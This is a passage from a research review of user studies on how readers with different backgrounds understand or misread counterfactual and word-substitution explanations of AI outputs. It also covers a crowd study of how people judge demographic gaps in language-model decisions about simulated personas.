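| Method | Completeness | Overall satisfaction | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.80 |
| FIZLE | 3.27 | 2.93 | 3.40 |
| iFlip | 5.10 | 5.13 | 4.83 |

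A counterfactual was complete if it sufficiently explained the model's decision. The raters could hardly judge this from an edited article, because they would have needed to know how the classifier reached its decision. But they could judge whether the edit produced a coherent article on a different topic, and the ratings probably reflect how well each method did that. The earlier methods often changed only part of a name or organization, which left the text unnatural and the label unchanged.

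A thorough rewrite may also read well and be more convincing than a small edit, but it can be less informative because the reader cannot tell which of the many changed words affected the label. In automatic tests on news articles with three language models as editors, iFlip's versions were less similar to the originals than those of either earlier method for two of the models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rating study was small. It had three raters and ten articles, so the averages are only a rough guide.

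Before using such ratings as evidence that chatbot users understand an explanation, researchers would need to show that people who rate a pair highly also draw the right conclusions from it. The satisfaction scores in Warren and colleagues' experiment are a reason to doubt that they do.

### Correcting misreadings in conversation

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested comprehension more directly by asking people which conclusions an explanation supports. They began with interviews of nine people who had no formal training in machine learning and had applied for a credit card before. A neural network had given an imaginary applicant, Alex, a score of 31 for a higher credit limit. Participants looked at three explanations of the score, one at a time, and answered the same questions from each:

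- Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did the current value of a certain feature help or hurt Alex?
- Would the score go up or down if that feature increased?
- What could Alex change to get a score of 50?

One of the explanations was a counterfactual, which answers only the last question. All nine participants understood that answer, including that Alex would have to make the suggested changes together. But seven also assumed that the features in the smallest set of changes had mattered most for the original score. Four inferred from the direction of a change whether the current value had helped or hurt the score. One of them reasoned that a feature that needed to increase "must have contributed negatively to the result before".

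A counterfactual shows only one way to a different outcome, so the assumption that it names the most important factors can be wrong. For example, a perfect payment record might account for most of an applicant's points but would never appear among the suggested improvements, because it cannot get any better.

Xuan and colleagues call an explanation leaky when readers can't tell which conclusions are valid without knowing hidden details of how the explanation works. Participants rarely concluded that this information was missing and instead made a plausible assumption. Similarly, in an earlier study by Xuan and colleagues, people understood the stated content but still inferred things it did not specify.

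Nine interviews are too few to establish how common the mistake is, but readers could easily make it with word substitution. The explanation draws attention only to the replaced word, so readers might take it for the most important word in the prompt. Other words may have about as large an effect, as the headline example from Goethals and colleagues showed.

Additional information did not reliably correct participants' misunderstandings. When they saw all three explanations together, they often relied on the one they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not resolve these misunderstandings either. One participant read about the actual importance of the features but still thought the ones in the counterfactual were important, because nothing in the conversation had challenged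 that assumption.

Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that tells people when an explanation cannot answer their question, and why, before presenting one that can. It uses a language model to compare the question with a prepared description of what the current explanation can and cannot show. Conventional programs calculate the explanations, which reduces the risk that the language model will invent one.

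Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people, 71% of whom reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. They left counterfactuals out of this test. Some participants saw each feature's contribution to the score, and others saw curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied. For each type of explanation, one group received only the explanation and a brief description of it, another used a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits without offering an alternative, and a third used the full Navigator.

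The chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognized this:

| Help before the test | Feature contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
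| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The improvement is large. Navigator users also answered more of the answerable questions correctly than people who had received only the explanation, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. They still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions shortly after using the chatbot.

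The help was also closely matched to the test. The prepared descriptions included common mistakes from the interviews, and most of the test questions were versions of the interview questions. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with ten for those without, so some of the benefit could have come from extra practice. The researchers did not test whether the benefit lasted.

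Ratings alone would have been misleading. Participants recognized the limits more than twice as often with the Navigator, but they did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand. Among those who saw feature contributions, people whose chatbot only pointed out limits rated the explanation as less detailed than people who received no help did. Learning what was missing from the explanation made it less satisfying to them.

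A similar chatbot could warn readers of a word-substitution explanation that one pair of prompts does not show which word matters most. Telling them which word does would be harder, because the system would first have to run many more prompts.

### Letting readers control the counterfactuals

Interactive explanations are another possible remedy, because readers can use them to test their own ideas. But studies that compare interactive and fixed explanations often give the interactive group more information, which makes it hard to tell whether control itself helped. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of control from the effect of extra information in a laboratory experiment with 64 students in Karlsruhe.

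The participants had to work out how a classifier used five numbers, labelled A to E, to choose between two outcomes. A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E were related only to each other. The labels had no real-world meaning, so participants could not rely on what they already believed about salaries or credit. They had 30 minutes to study ten cases, and could generate sets of ten counterfactuals for any case as often as they liked.

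In the fixed group, the program always generated counterfactuals with the same settings. In the randomized group, it varied which features it was more likely to change and sometimes excluded a feature. Participants in the user-controlled group made these choices themselves with sliders.

| Measure | Fixed | Randomized | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
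| Self-reported understanding (1–7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

The user-controlled group explored about twice as much as the fixed group, counting the cases they opened and the counterfactuals they generated. But they did not understand the classifier any better, and they found the task more demanding and frustrating. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

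The fixed group reported a better understanding of the algorithm than the user-controlled group did. Kölmel and colleagues see this as consistent with the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complicated systems. But the groups' test scores were similar, so struggling with the sliders may instead have made the user-controlled group underestimate what it had learned.

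The experiment had only about 21 people per group and could have missed a moderate benefit. Scores were high, which left limited room for improvement. No group worked without counterfactuals, so the experiment does not show how much anyone learned from them. The researchers also excluded six people who incorrectly answered questions about counterfactuals or the application, and who may have been the most likely to misread the explanations.

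Kölmel and colleagues call their participants non-experts, but all 64 were students of technical or engineering subjects, so they were not typical lay readers. Thirty studied computer science, and 45 reported some or profound knowledge of AI, though most participants knew little or nothing about explainable AI. If people with this background found the sliders demanding, readers without it would probably find them at least as demanding.

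User input had better results in a game described in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025). Players chose plants to feed an imaginary creature and tried to learn which diets improved its health. Of 101 participants, 70 completed the experiment, including 24 in a control group that received no explanations. Counterfactuals from a method called UFCE, which takes the user's preferences into account, improved players' performance, comprehension, satisfaction and trust.

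That comparison does not isolate the effect of giving players control, because the UFCE group also had information the control group lacked. Players also relied more on UFCE's suggestions than on those of another method that used their input. This was reasonable in a game where the model's output determined whether the creature became healthier, but it could do harm when a model's advice about the real world is bad.

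Readers may benefit more from seeing several counterfactuals than from controlling how a program generates them. Kölmel and colleagues cite an experiment by Bove and colleagues on loan applications, in which people who explored several counterfactuals understood more and were more satisfied than those who saw one. They also mention an interactive counterfactual interface by Cheng and colleagues, which experts and non-experts rated as useful and enjoyable. That interface is for language models, the subject of this report, but ratings do not show what users understood.

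Chatbot users already have plenty of control because they can change any word in a prompt. The Karlsruhe result would apply to them if they also explored more without knowing what each edit was meant to test. Prompts allow far more edits than five sliders do, but familiar words may make useful comparisons easier to think of. Kölmel and colleagues recommend short guidance on what users can learn from each action. For a chatbot, this could be a suggestion to reword the prompt without changing its meaning and see whether the answer changes.

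## Studies comparing readers with different backgrounds

When researchers write that a reader's background matters, they may mean AI training, knowledge of the subject, general education or earlier experience with explanations. A cardiologist who reads a program's explanation of a patient's heart risk, for example, may know nothing about machine learning. Other readers are well educated but trained in neither medicine nor machine learning, or have read dozens of such explanations in paid online studies. Stereotypes also count as background, especially when a model's answers concern social groups. These characteristics often occur together in the same person, and few studies separate them.

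None of the studies below used word-substitution explanations of a chatbot's answers. The closest ones used counterfactuals about health data.

### What readers add to an explanation

For *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific. Of these, 79% reported no or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms, and about 70% had no education or job in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The researchers did not ask how much participants knew about medicine, the subject of the study.

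Participants read about a program that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four explanations, each about a different person and disease:

- The model's structure, as a decision tree or an equation.
- A feature importance chart, which ranked the measurements by how much the model relied on them overall.
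- A decision surface, a picture of how one person's prediction would change as two measurements varied.
- A counterfactual, a sentence about changing two of the measurements.

The models were simple enough that the researchers could check each explanation against the model, so unfaithful explanations did not cause participants' misreadings.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement was about information in the explanation, such as which measurement was the most important in the chart. The other was about something relevant that the explanation left out, so the right answer was "cannot infer". For example, the chart showed how much the model relied on BMI and insulin, but not whether higher values would raise the predicted risk. The counterfactual showed which changes would alter a prediction, but not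 whether the two measurements it mentioned had been the most important.

| Explanation | Correct about stated information | Correct about unstated information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the coefficients of the study's statistical model. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so participants did worse than chance on the unstated information in the chart. On average they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was correct for four.

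Participants most often read too much into the chart and the decision surface, which they also found easiest to understand. Xuan and colleagues conclude that an explanation can mislead people because it is easy to follow. Participants did best on unstated information when shown counterfactuals, but they may not have read them more carefully. They rated counterfactuals harder to understand and less detailed than the chart or the decision surface, and only about half answered the question about stated information correctly. Some may have chosen "cannot infer" because they were confused. Even so, 61% missed the right answer on unstated information. Most people interviewed for the later Explanation Navigator study also thought the features in a counterfactual were the most important.

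Participants who did well on the stated information did not do significantly better on the unstated information. A comprehension test that covers only the content of an explanation would therefore not show whether readers misjudge what it leaves out. Confidence was also an unreliable sign of understanding. With the chart and the model's structure, people who misjudged the unstated information were significantly more confident than those who recognized that it was missing, but with counterfactuals the difference was not significant.

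### General education

In the same study, people with more education scored higher on both kinds of statement. Each step on a five-level scale, from less than high school to a graduate degree, was associated with 0.17 more correct answers to the four questions about unstated information. The expected difference between a high school graduate and someone with a graduate degree is therefore about half a question. Cheng and colleagues, cited by Xuan and colleagues, also found a link between education and understanding in their study of a university admissions algorithm.

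Xuan and colleagues compare this result to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a topic also fail to notice their mistakes. But people with more schooling may have more practice with tests in which "cannot infer" is a possible answer. The study can't separate the effect of that practice from the effect of understanding explanations better.

Participants with a technical background averaged 2.74 out of 4 on stated information, compared with 2.46 for those without one. The technical group had no significant advantage on unstated information, where people misread the explanations most. Within that group, scores on stated information fell as education rose. People who were better at reading graphs also scored slightly lower on stated information. It's hard to see why more education or skill with graphs would lower scores, and some of these patterns may be due to chance,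 since only 61 participants had technical training and there were many combinations to test.

### Training in AI

Participants' self-rated knowledge of machine learning had no significant relationship with their scores. This is weak evidence against a benefit of training in AI, because only seven of the 200 reported even moderate knowledge and nobody reported more. Other researchers have collected such ratings without analyzing their effect. In the study for *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants rated their AI knowledge and experience from 0 to 10 before receiving one of several kinds of explanation or none. Counterfactuals with a single alternative value did not significantly improve understanding or trust, while those with a range of values did. The paper leaves the role of individual differences to future research.

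In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared two groups chosen to differ as much as possible in their knowledge of AI. One group had 96 students from an AI course at an American university, who had to pass a knowledge test. The other had 83 Mechanical Turk workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. All participants were adults aged 25 or under, and the two groups had similar levels of education.

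Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that took the same actions but "thought out loud" differently. One gave reasons in everyday language, one only announced its moves, such as "I will move right", and one displayed unlabelled numbers. These numbers were the program's estimates of how good each available action was. They determined the robot's choice but did not show why the program rated one action above another.

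Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable their explanations were. The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall. The AI students had about 2.2 times the other group's odds of giving the robot with numbers a higher rank. They considered it more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves, even though they found it harder to understand.

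Many students believed that they could use the numbers to diagnose the robot's failures. They had already taken exams on this type of algorithm, but only a small minority worked out what the numbers meant. Some people without AI training were also impressed by the numbers, because they took their own inability to understand them as a sign of the robot's higher intelligence. The group without AI training also took the simple announcements as confirmation that the robot was working properly, which the researchers had not intended.

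Both groups therefore added to what they saw, and their training seems to have affected what they added. A trained reader of a word-substitution explanation might likewise assume a technical cause, such as biased training data, that the pair of answers does not establish.

That comparison is speculative because a row of unlabelled numbers is very different from two answers in ordinary language. Rankings have no correct answer, so the experiment did not measure how often each group misunderstood the robots. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not randomly assign people to the groups, and that the groups may have differed in their use of technology. Students who had just taken an AI course may also have treated the numbers as a puzzle they were expected to solve.

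Professionals make similar mistakes with the tools of their own field. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites Kaur and colleagues' finding that data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023), probably drawing on the same research, adds that people who have spent a long time building a model may accept an explanation more readily if it fits what they already believe. Lay readers rarely have that motive. The ten machine-learning students in Yin and Neubig's experiment gained only a few percentage points from highlighted words, so specialists don't necessarily learn much from an explanation either.

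Training in AI can help people ask better questions. Ehsan and colleagues describe a workplace study in which business analysts took an AI system's accuracy score as a sign of whether the system was good or bad overall, while data scientists looking at the same score considered which kinds of mistakes the system was making.

### Knowledge of the subject

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, varied knowledge of the subject without comparing different people. They asked 96 native English speakers to judge how a neural network had classified handwritten numerals. Half of the images showed the digits that English speakers use every day, and the rest showed numerals from Kannada, an Indian language whose script the researchers expected to be unfamiliar. Participants saw a typical example of each numeral beforehand.

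The explanation for each classification was three similar images from the network's training data, which are examples rather than counterfactuals. Each half of the experiment had 21 images, nine of which the network had misclassified.

| Result | Familiar numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications recognized as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Misclassifications recognized as wrong | 77% | 43% |
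| Helpfulness of explanations for misclassifications (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Among people who gave a non-neutral rating to a misclassified Kannada numeral, more than half accepted the classification as correct. They still rated the explanations for these mistakes as fairly helpful.

Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not help people spot mistakes in the unfamiliar Kannada numerals. But everyone saw explanations, so the experiment does not show how people would have done without them. An earlier experiment with familiar digits did include a group that saw no explanations, and it found that explanations made the network's mistakes seem less wrong. The effect of familiarity is more convincing because the same people judged both sets of numerals, so differences in their education or AI training cannot account for the gap. The Kannada images might have been harder for some other reason,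 although the researchers matched the two sets for visual similarity.

Other research suggests the same. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a study in which Wang and Yin tested whether four kinds of explanation help people trust a model to the right degree. None helped people who knew little about the subject, while two modestly helped people who knew more. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), from the same research group as Ford and Keane's experiment, suggests that familiarity with a subject may matter more than the counterfactuals.

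In an experiment by Dikmen and Burns, described by Ford and Keane, non-experts chose investments with the help of an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. The researchers also told some participants why each factor mattered for the decision. These participants made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and reported trusting it less. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between people whose knowledge already differs.

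Tešić and Hahn asked participants to give a friend advice about his salary. They expect counterfactuals to influence people's causal beliefs at least as much in less familiar subjects, but have not tested this. The concern is plausible for chatbots because people often ask them about subjects they do not know well. For example, a patient who compares two diagnoses from a chatbot has little to check them against.

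Knowing the subject does not guarantee that someone will understand a counterfactual. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) takes its title from a judge's response to counterfactual explanations of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool used in decisions about releasing defendants. The explanations described changes to a defendant's record, such as adding a pending charge, that would have led to a stricter recommendation. The judge saw no reason to change a decision because of things that had not happened.

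The judge was right that the facts about the defendant were the same, but the explanation was about how the tool arrives at its recommendations, and the judge's objection did not address that. Another response made better use of the format. It was that a judge might trust the tool less if a hypothetical change to the defendant's profile changed its recommendation a lot. A chatbot user could object to an edited prompt in the same way as the judge, and dismiss it as a question that nobody asked.

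### Experience with explanations and chatbots

More than a third of the participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues had taken part in similar research before. They understood stated information about as well as the other participants did, with average scores of 2.50 and 2.51 out of 4 respectively. The researchers nevertheless report that experience was associated with a better understanding of stated information, and suggest that explanations might teach people about AI. This result comes from a statistical model in which the effect of experience varies with education, and the coefficient they cite applies only to people at the very bottom of the education scale. Experience was not significantly related to understanding of unstated information.

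Experience with chatbots may affect how people use explanations that a chatbot delivers. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) studied 34 people who used a program that predicts the risk of heart disease. Fourteen were "novice" users with little or no experience of chatbots. The other 20 were "informed" users who had used chatbots before but had no technical knowledge of AI.

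Participants took the role of a patient. A conventional algorithm found changes, for example to BMI, that would lower the predicted risk. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then turned these counterfactuals into step-by-step advice and answered questions about them. The screen also showed the patient's measurements next to the recommended ranges, and participants could adjust the values to see how the prediction changed.

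Novices and informed users had to find out which factors had raised the patient's risk, how the patient could lower it and what a particular change would do. Most people in both groups succeeded, but informed users scored about 19% higher on average (*p* = 0.006) and asked more follow-up questions. One informed user asked the chatbot what a ballpoint pen is for, to see whether it would answer an unrelated question. Novices often just thanked the chatbot or agreed with its suggestions.

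Thirteen of 20 informed users (65%) used the visual explanations to check the chatbot's advice, compared with four of 14 novices (about 29%). If the two groups were equally likely to check, a gap at least this wide would still appear about 8% of the time. The result does not establish a difference, but it is worth following up in a larger study.

The other comparisons were not statistically significant:

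| Measure | Direction of the difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported ability to act on the advice | Higher for informed users | 0.087 |
| Self-reported understanding | About 11% higher for informed users | 0.064 |
| Trust | About 3% higher for novices | 0.586 |
| Effort and strain | Similar | 0.33 |

The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed real differences in understanding. The difference in trust was so small that it is weak evidence that novices trusted the chatbot more.

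Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that novices relied on the chatbot too much, but they did not measure this. They found no false or harmful statements in the conversations, so accepting the advice without checking it was not necessarily a mistake. A better test would include some bad advice and record who noticed it.

The participants were also an unusual group of volunteers, mainly from online groups about heart disease and a Pilates studio, and the researchers chose people who already knew something about the disease from a patient's point of view. Participants counted as "informed" just for having used chatbots, which more than a billion people now do. These users may have scored higher because they were more comfortable with computers or knew how to phrase a question for a chatbot, rather than because they understood counterfactuals better.

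### Would training prevent misreading?

Most of the evidence in these studies is correlational, so it doesn't establish that more training would stop lay readers from misreading explanations. People choose whether to go to university, take an AI course or use a chatbot, and those who do may already differ from others in how carefully they read. The samples were also small or made up of people who chose to take part in online research. Readers who had studied AI still drew unsupported conclusions.

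Experiments in which the researchers decided who received help give better evidence, but the help was much more specific than a course in AI. Dikmen and Burns gave people information about the investments they were shown, and Tešić and Hahn gave people a note warning against the exact mistake the experiment measured. Both kinds of help changed people's judgments during the experiments. These results are a reason to try short, specific instructions, but they provide little evidence on whether general knowledge of machine learning would have the same effect.

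Training also requires a correct interpretation to teach. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) argues that many popular explanation methods produce numbers with no defined meaning, and that this leads to mistakes. Papers often warn against misuses of an explanation but rarely describe its correct use. On this view, the lack of a defined meaning is part of the reason experts misread such explanations.

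Word-substitution explanations have an advantage here, because a pair consists of two prompts and the model's answers. A teacher could explain in a few minutes that the pair does not show which word matters most, or whether harmless rewording would also have changed the answer. To test this lesson, researchers could randomly assign lay people to it or to an equally long one on another topic. They could then ask both groups what follows from a set of new pairs, with "cannot infer" among the answers, and repeat the test some weeks later.

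## A crowd study of outputs that differ by demographic group

Readers who know that one pair can establish little still have to decide whether the difference it shows is a problem. When the two answers concern different kinds of people, that judgment draws on the reader's existing beliefs about them, including stereotypes. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 8,010 such judgments from 500 American adults for *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. Each case showed how a language model's decisions in the same everyday situation differed by the race, gender identity or political ideology of the person in it.

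Of the large studies, this one comes closest to testing how lay people read a word-substitution explanation in which the replaced word names a social group. But participants saw summaries of decisions about simulated people instead of two chatbot answers, and the study did not present the differences as explanations.

### Twenty personas per group

The method comes from *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025). A language model receives a demographic label, writes a short description of an imaginary person, called a persona, and then decides what that person would do in a given situation. Li and colleagues wrote four situations by hand. Alexander and colleagues wanted hundreds, so they took 268 activities from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how Americans spend their days, and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology in turn. OpenAI's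 GPT-5.4 wrote situations with two reasonable actions for these 804 pairings. The text had to avoid hinting at which groups the researchers were comparing.

In one situation, someone is at home when the front doorknob rattles and the doorbell camera shows a stranger lingering outside. The security app offers two options, speaking through the doorbell or setting off an outdoor siren. GPT-5.4 chose to speak for 17 of 20 male personas, 9 of 20 non-binary personas and 4 of 20 female personas. The gap is the highest rate minus the lowest:

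17/20 − 4/20 = 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65

Groups of 20 can differ substantially by chance. If the model had chosen each action half the time for everyone, the average gap would be about 0.19 with three groups and about 0.28 with six, the number in the race cases. Alexander and colleagues therefore kept a case only if a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise less than 5% of the time when all groups had the same underlying rate.

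They also searched deliberately for gaps. They tried each situation on about a third of the personas and dropped it if the gap was below 0.12. They then told GPT-5.4 how small the gap had been and asked for a new situation, up to three times. Their significance tests did not correct for these extra attempts. Because they searched for gaps, as CELL searches for a flip, the 506 cases they kept show that gaps exist in all 17 areas of daily life in the survey, but not how common the gaps are.

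Most of the gaps are probably not due to chance. Alexander and colleagues gave 306 of the situations, with the same personas, to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The groups came out in a broadly similar order in 93% of cases for Gemini and 94% for Qwen.

But the personas differed in much more than the label. The prompt for writing them included a question about the coming decision. In the doorbell case, the question was what the person would do first about a stranger testing the handle. GPT-5.4 could therefore have described a woman as wary of strangers before it chose an action for her. The other two models then read the same description, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have made the same assumption themselves.

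Li and colleagues tested how much the persona descriptions matter. In a scenario about a possible flood, GPT-4o's decisions to evacuate or stay differed significantly by gender and by race when it had written the personas for that scenario. Both differences disappeared when the personas consisted of only a name and a label, and when the descriptions were written without the flood in mind. Replacing "man" with "woman" in a prompt might likewise change nothing, even where the persona method finds a large gap. The gaps in the crowd study are therefore better evidence of what a model assumes when it invents a member of a group than of how its output changes when only the group word in a prompt is replaced.

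### Choosing a case for review

Alexander and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and required only that they live in the United States and be proficient in English, so most were probably lay readers. The 306 cases covered the 17 areas of life evenly. Participants saw two cases side by side, each with the situation, pictures of the two actions and a short description of the largest difference between groups. The researchers told participants that AI characters were role-playing different demographics, and asked them which case should have priority for an AI-bias review. In the first phase, 199 people made ten choices each and could explain them in writing. Later, another 301 people made 20 choices each without writing explanations.

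A reminder also told participants that both differences were statistically significant, so they did not have to consider whether chance or harmless rewording had produced what they saw, as the reader of an ordinary pair should. Participants had to pick one case, so their choice shows only that this case seemed more worth reviewing than the other.

Participants often disagreed with each other. On repeated comparisons, they picked the same case 52.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. But their opinions were less random than this figure suggests. If 62% of people preferred one case and 38% the other in every comparison, two people chosen at random would still agree only about 52.9% of the time.

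A weak majority preference of this kind can produce a ranking if enough people vote. Alexander and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each case a score *β* so that the probability of choosing case *i* over case *j* is:

*e*^*β*ᵢ / (*e*^*β*ᵢ + *e*^*β*ⱼ)

With about 52 comparisons per case, 36 cases ranked clearly above average and 34 clearly below. Randomly shuffled choices would have produced about 17 cases in these two groups combined. The other 236 cases could not be distinguished from the average, so small differences in rank mean little.

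| Situation and choice | Groups compared | Gap | All 20 personas alike in some group | Rank of 306 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a job interview: join a conversation or sit apart | Race | 0.65 | Yes | 1 |
| Painful rash: book through an app or call a clinic | Race | 0.90 | Yes | 12 |
| Stranger at the door: speak or set off the siren | Gender identity | 0.65 | No | 29 |
| Household tasks: shared reminders or a paper planner | Political ideology | 1.00 | Yes | 80 |
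| Name tag for a class: preprinted or homemade | Gender identity | 0.50 | Yes | 276 |
| Fishing tournament: visitors' tent or dockside | Race | 0.65 | No | 278 |
| Bedtime book: read an extra page or turn out the light | Political ideology | 0.45 | No | 306 |

Three of these cases have the same gap of 0.65 but rank 1st, 29th and 278th. Across all 306 cases, larger gaps were associated with higher priority only for political ideology (*r* = 0.26), and even there gap size accounted for about 7% of the variation in priority. For race and gender identity, the correlations were close to zero (0.04 and 0.06).

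Participants gave higher priority to cases in which the model made the same decision for every persona in some group, and to cases that two independent raters had judged higher-stakes. One participant chose a case about a rash over one about a name tag because irritated skin could be a sign of a health problem. Another chose a case about a meal over one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats". Participants gave the situation as their reason in 42.5% of choices, but the area of life it came from explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority. Together, unanimity, stakes, the size of the gap, the type of group and how often the situation arises explained 30%.

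Readers need to see many personas to tell whether the model treats every member of a group alike. A single before-and-after pair can't show this, so it leaves out one of the clearest signs of stereotyping that these participants had.

### Four readings of a difference

The written explanations partly explain why people disagreed. After removing empty and off-task answers, Alexander and colleagues had 451 explanations from 88 people, covering 102 of the cases. In 45 of the explanations, participants took the model's decisions to imply traits of real groups, even though the instructions had said that the characters were simulated. One participant called liberal personas who ordered food through an app "too lazy". Another complained that the fishing case made Hispanic people seem more outgoing than Native Americans. The first participant made the kind of mistake that Tešić and Hahn measured,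 taking a fact about a model for a fact about the world, but the second was criticizing what the model's output implied.

According to Alexander and colleagues, participants considered whether group membership was a legitimate reason for the choice and whether the difference matched what they expected of the group. The combinations produced four readings:

| Reading | Legitimate reason? | Matches expectations? | Explanations |
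|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | No | Yes | 40 |
| Arbitrary | No | No, or no expectation | 27 |
| Realistic | Yes | Yes | 28 |
| Distorted | Yes | No, or no expectation | 51 |

One participant worried that a case might stereotype women as having less mechanical intuition. Another found a racial difference in repairing things arbitrary, because some people of any race are handy and others are not. A third thought a result seemed distorted because they doubted that liberals would choose an app 100% of the time. A fourth found it realistic that non-binary people would rather pay at the gas pump than go inside, because they could understand why.

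Participants tended to flag the first, second and fourth readings in the table for review and to set realistic cases aside. But those who called a result distorted accepted that the group might matter. They thought the model had described the group inaccurately, so a more believable generalization might have satisfied them.

The counts probably understate how often people found a difference realistic. Participants were explaining why they had chosen a case, so someone who passed over another case because it seemed normal had little reason to mention it. Of the 451 explanations, 389 discussed only the chosen case. The explanations also came from fewer than half of the people in the first phase, and people may have thought of their reasons after choosing.

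Participants mentioned stereotyping or racism in 21% of explanations about race, compared with 7% for gender identity and 5% for political ideology. One wrote that race "should have nothing to do with" whether a person fixes something or submits a claim. A reader who thinks this way would object to a small racial gap as much as to a large one. Many participants thought politics could plausibly influence behavior, so they may have objected only when the gap looked excessive. Alexander and colleagues suggest this as one reason the size of the gap mattered only for political ideology.

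### When a difference seems believable

In the doorbell case, one participant objected that the AI "made it seem like females were scared of anyone ringing the doorbell". Another accepted the same result: "it definitely fits that a woman would choose to use the siren". A third thought it "highlighted something about our society". Thirty other cases drew opposing interpretations.

A reader can therefore understand a difference correctly and still see no problem, because it confirms a stereotype they hold. This limits how well word-substitution explanations can expose bias. The pairs that best reveal a model's stereotypes may be the least surprising to readers who share them.

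The same habit can lead people to object for the wrong reason. In one case, the model had male personas call caregivers more often than female personas, and a participant thought the numbers must be wrong because women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure". Nine explanations rejected a difference because it contradicted a familiar stereotype, and 13 defended a difference by using a stereotype.

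The model often chose the more private option for non-binary personas. In one case it had all 20 make their own name tags, and in another it sent all 20 to a quieter restroom farther away. Participants often found such choices believable and gave gender identity cases the lowest priority overall. Alexander and colleagues do not establish that participants gave these cases low priority because they found the choices believable.

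Earlier research on image search supports the idea that plausibility acts as a filter. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson found that people rated results higher when the images fit the stereotype for a career. Changing the proportion of men and women in the results could also change people's beliefs about the real workforce. A biased output may therefore strengthen the belief that makes it seem realistic.

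Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, measured people's stereotypes with a standard questionnaire instead of inferring them from explanations. The crowd study had no such separate measure. The researchers showed about 280 people in Britain, the United States and India sets of nine images and later asked how objective the search results were. People who scored higher on benevolent sexism, a positive but traditional view of women, were less likely to question the results for "smart person", which mostly showed men, and "warm person", which mostly showed women. This link is correlational, and the researchers did not find it for the other two skewed searches, "aggressive person" and "anxious person".

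A reader who calls a difference realistic may be right about the average. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o's decisions with six predictions from research on human behavior, such as that women evacuate more often than men, and the decisions matched all six in direction. But the model also produced extremes that are hard to believe of any real group. When authorities advised people not to join a protest, 99 of 100 Asian personas complied, while none of the Black or Native American personas did. The results also contradicted one another. In the flood situation, nearly all conservative personas stayed home, while 73% of the personas described by gender evacuated, even though people described by gender would include conservatives. A reader who saw only one of these comparisons could not notice the contradiction.

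Some readers may not notice a difference unless someone describes it to them. *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025) reports three experiments in which 769 people examined a system for recognizing facial expressions. According to Penn State's account of the research, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants failed to notice bias even when the training photos used white faces for happiness and Black faces for sadness. They were more likely to see a problem when the system made more mistakes about one race than another. Training photos are different from chatbot answers, but a person comparing two long answers also has to find the pattern before judging it. Participants in the crowd study could skip that step because they had captions.

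### Disagreement about bias and personalization

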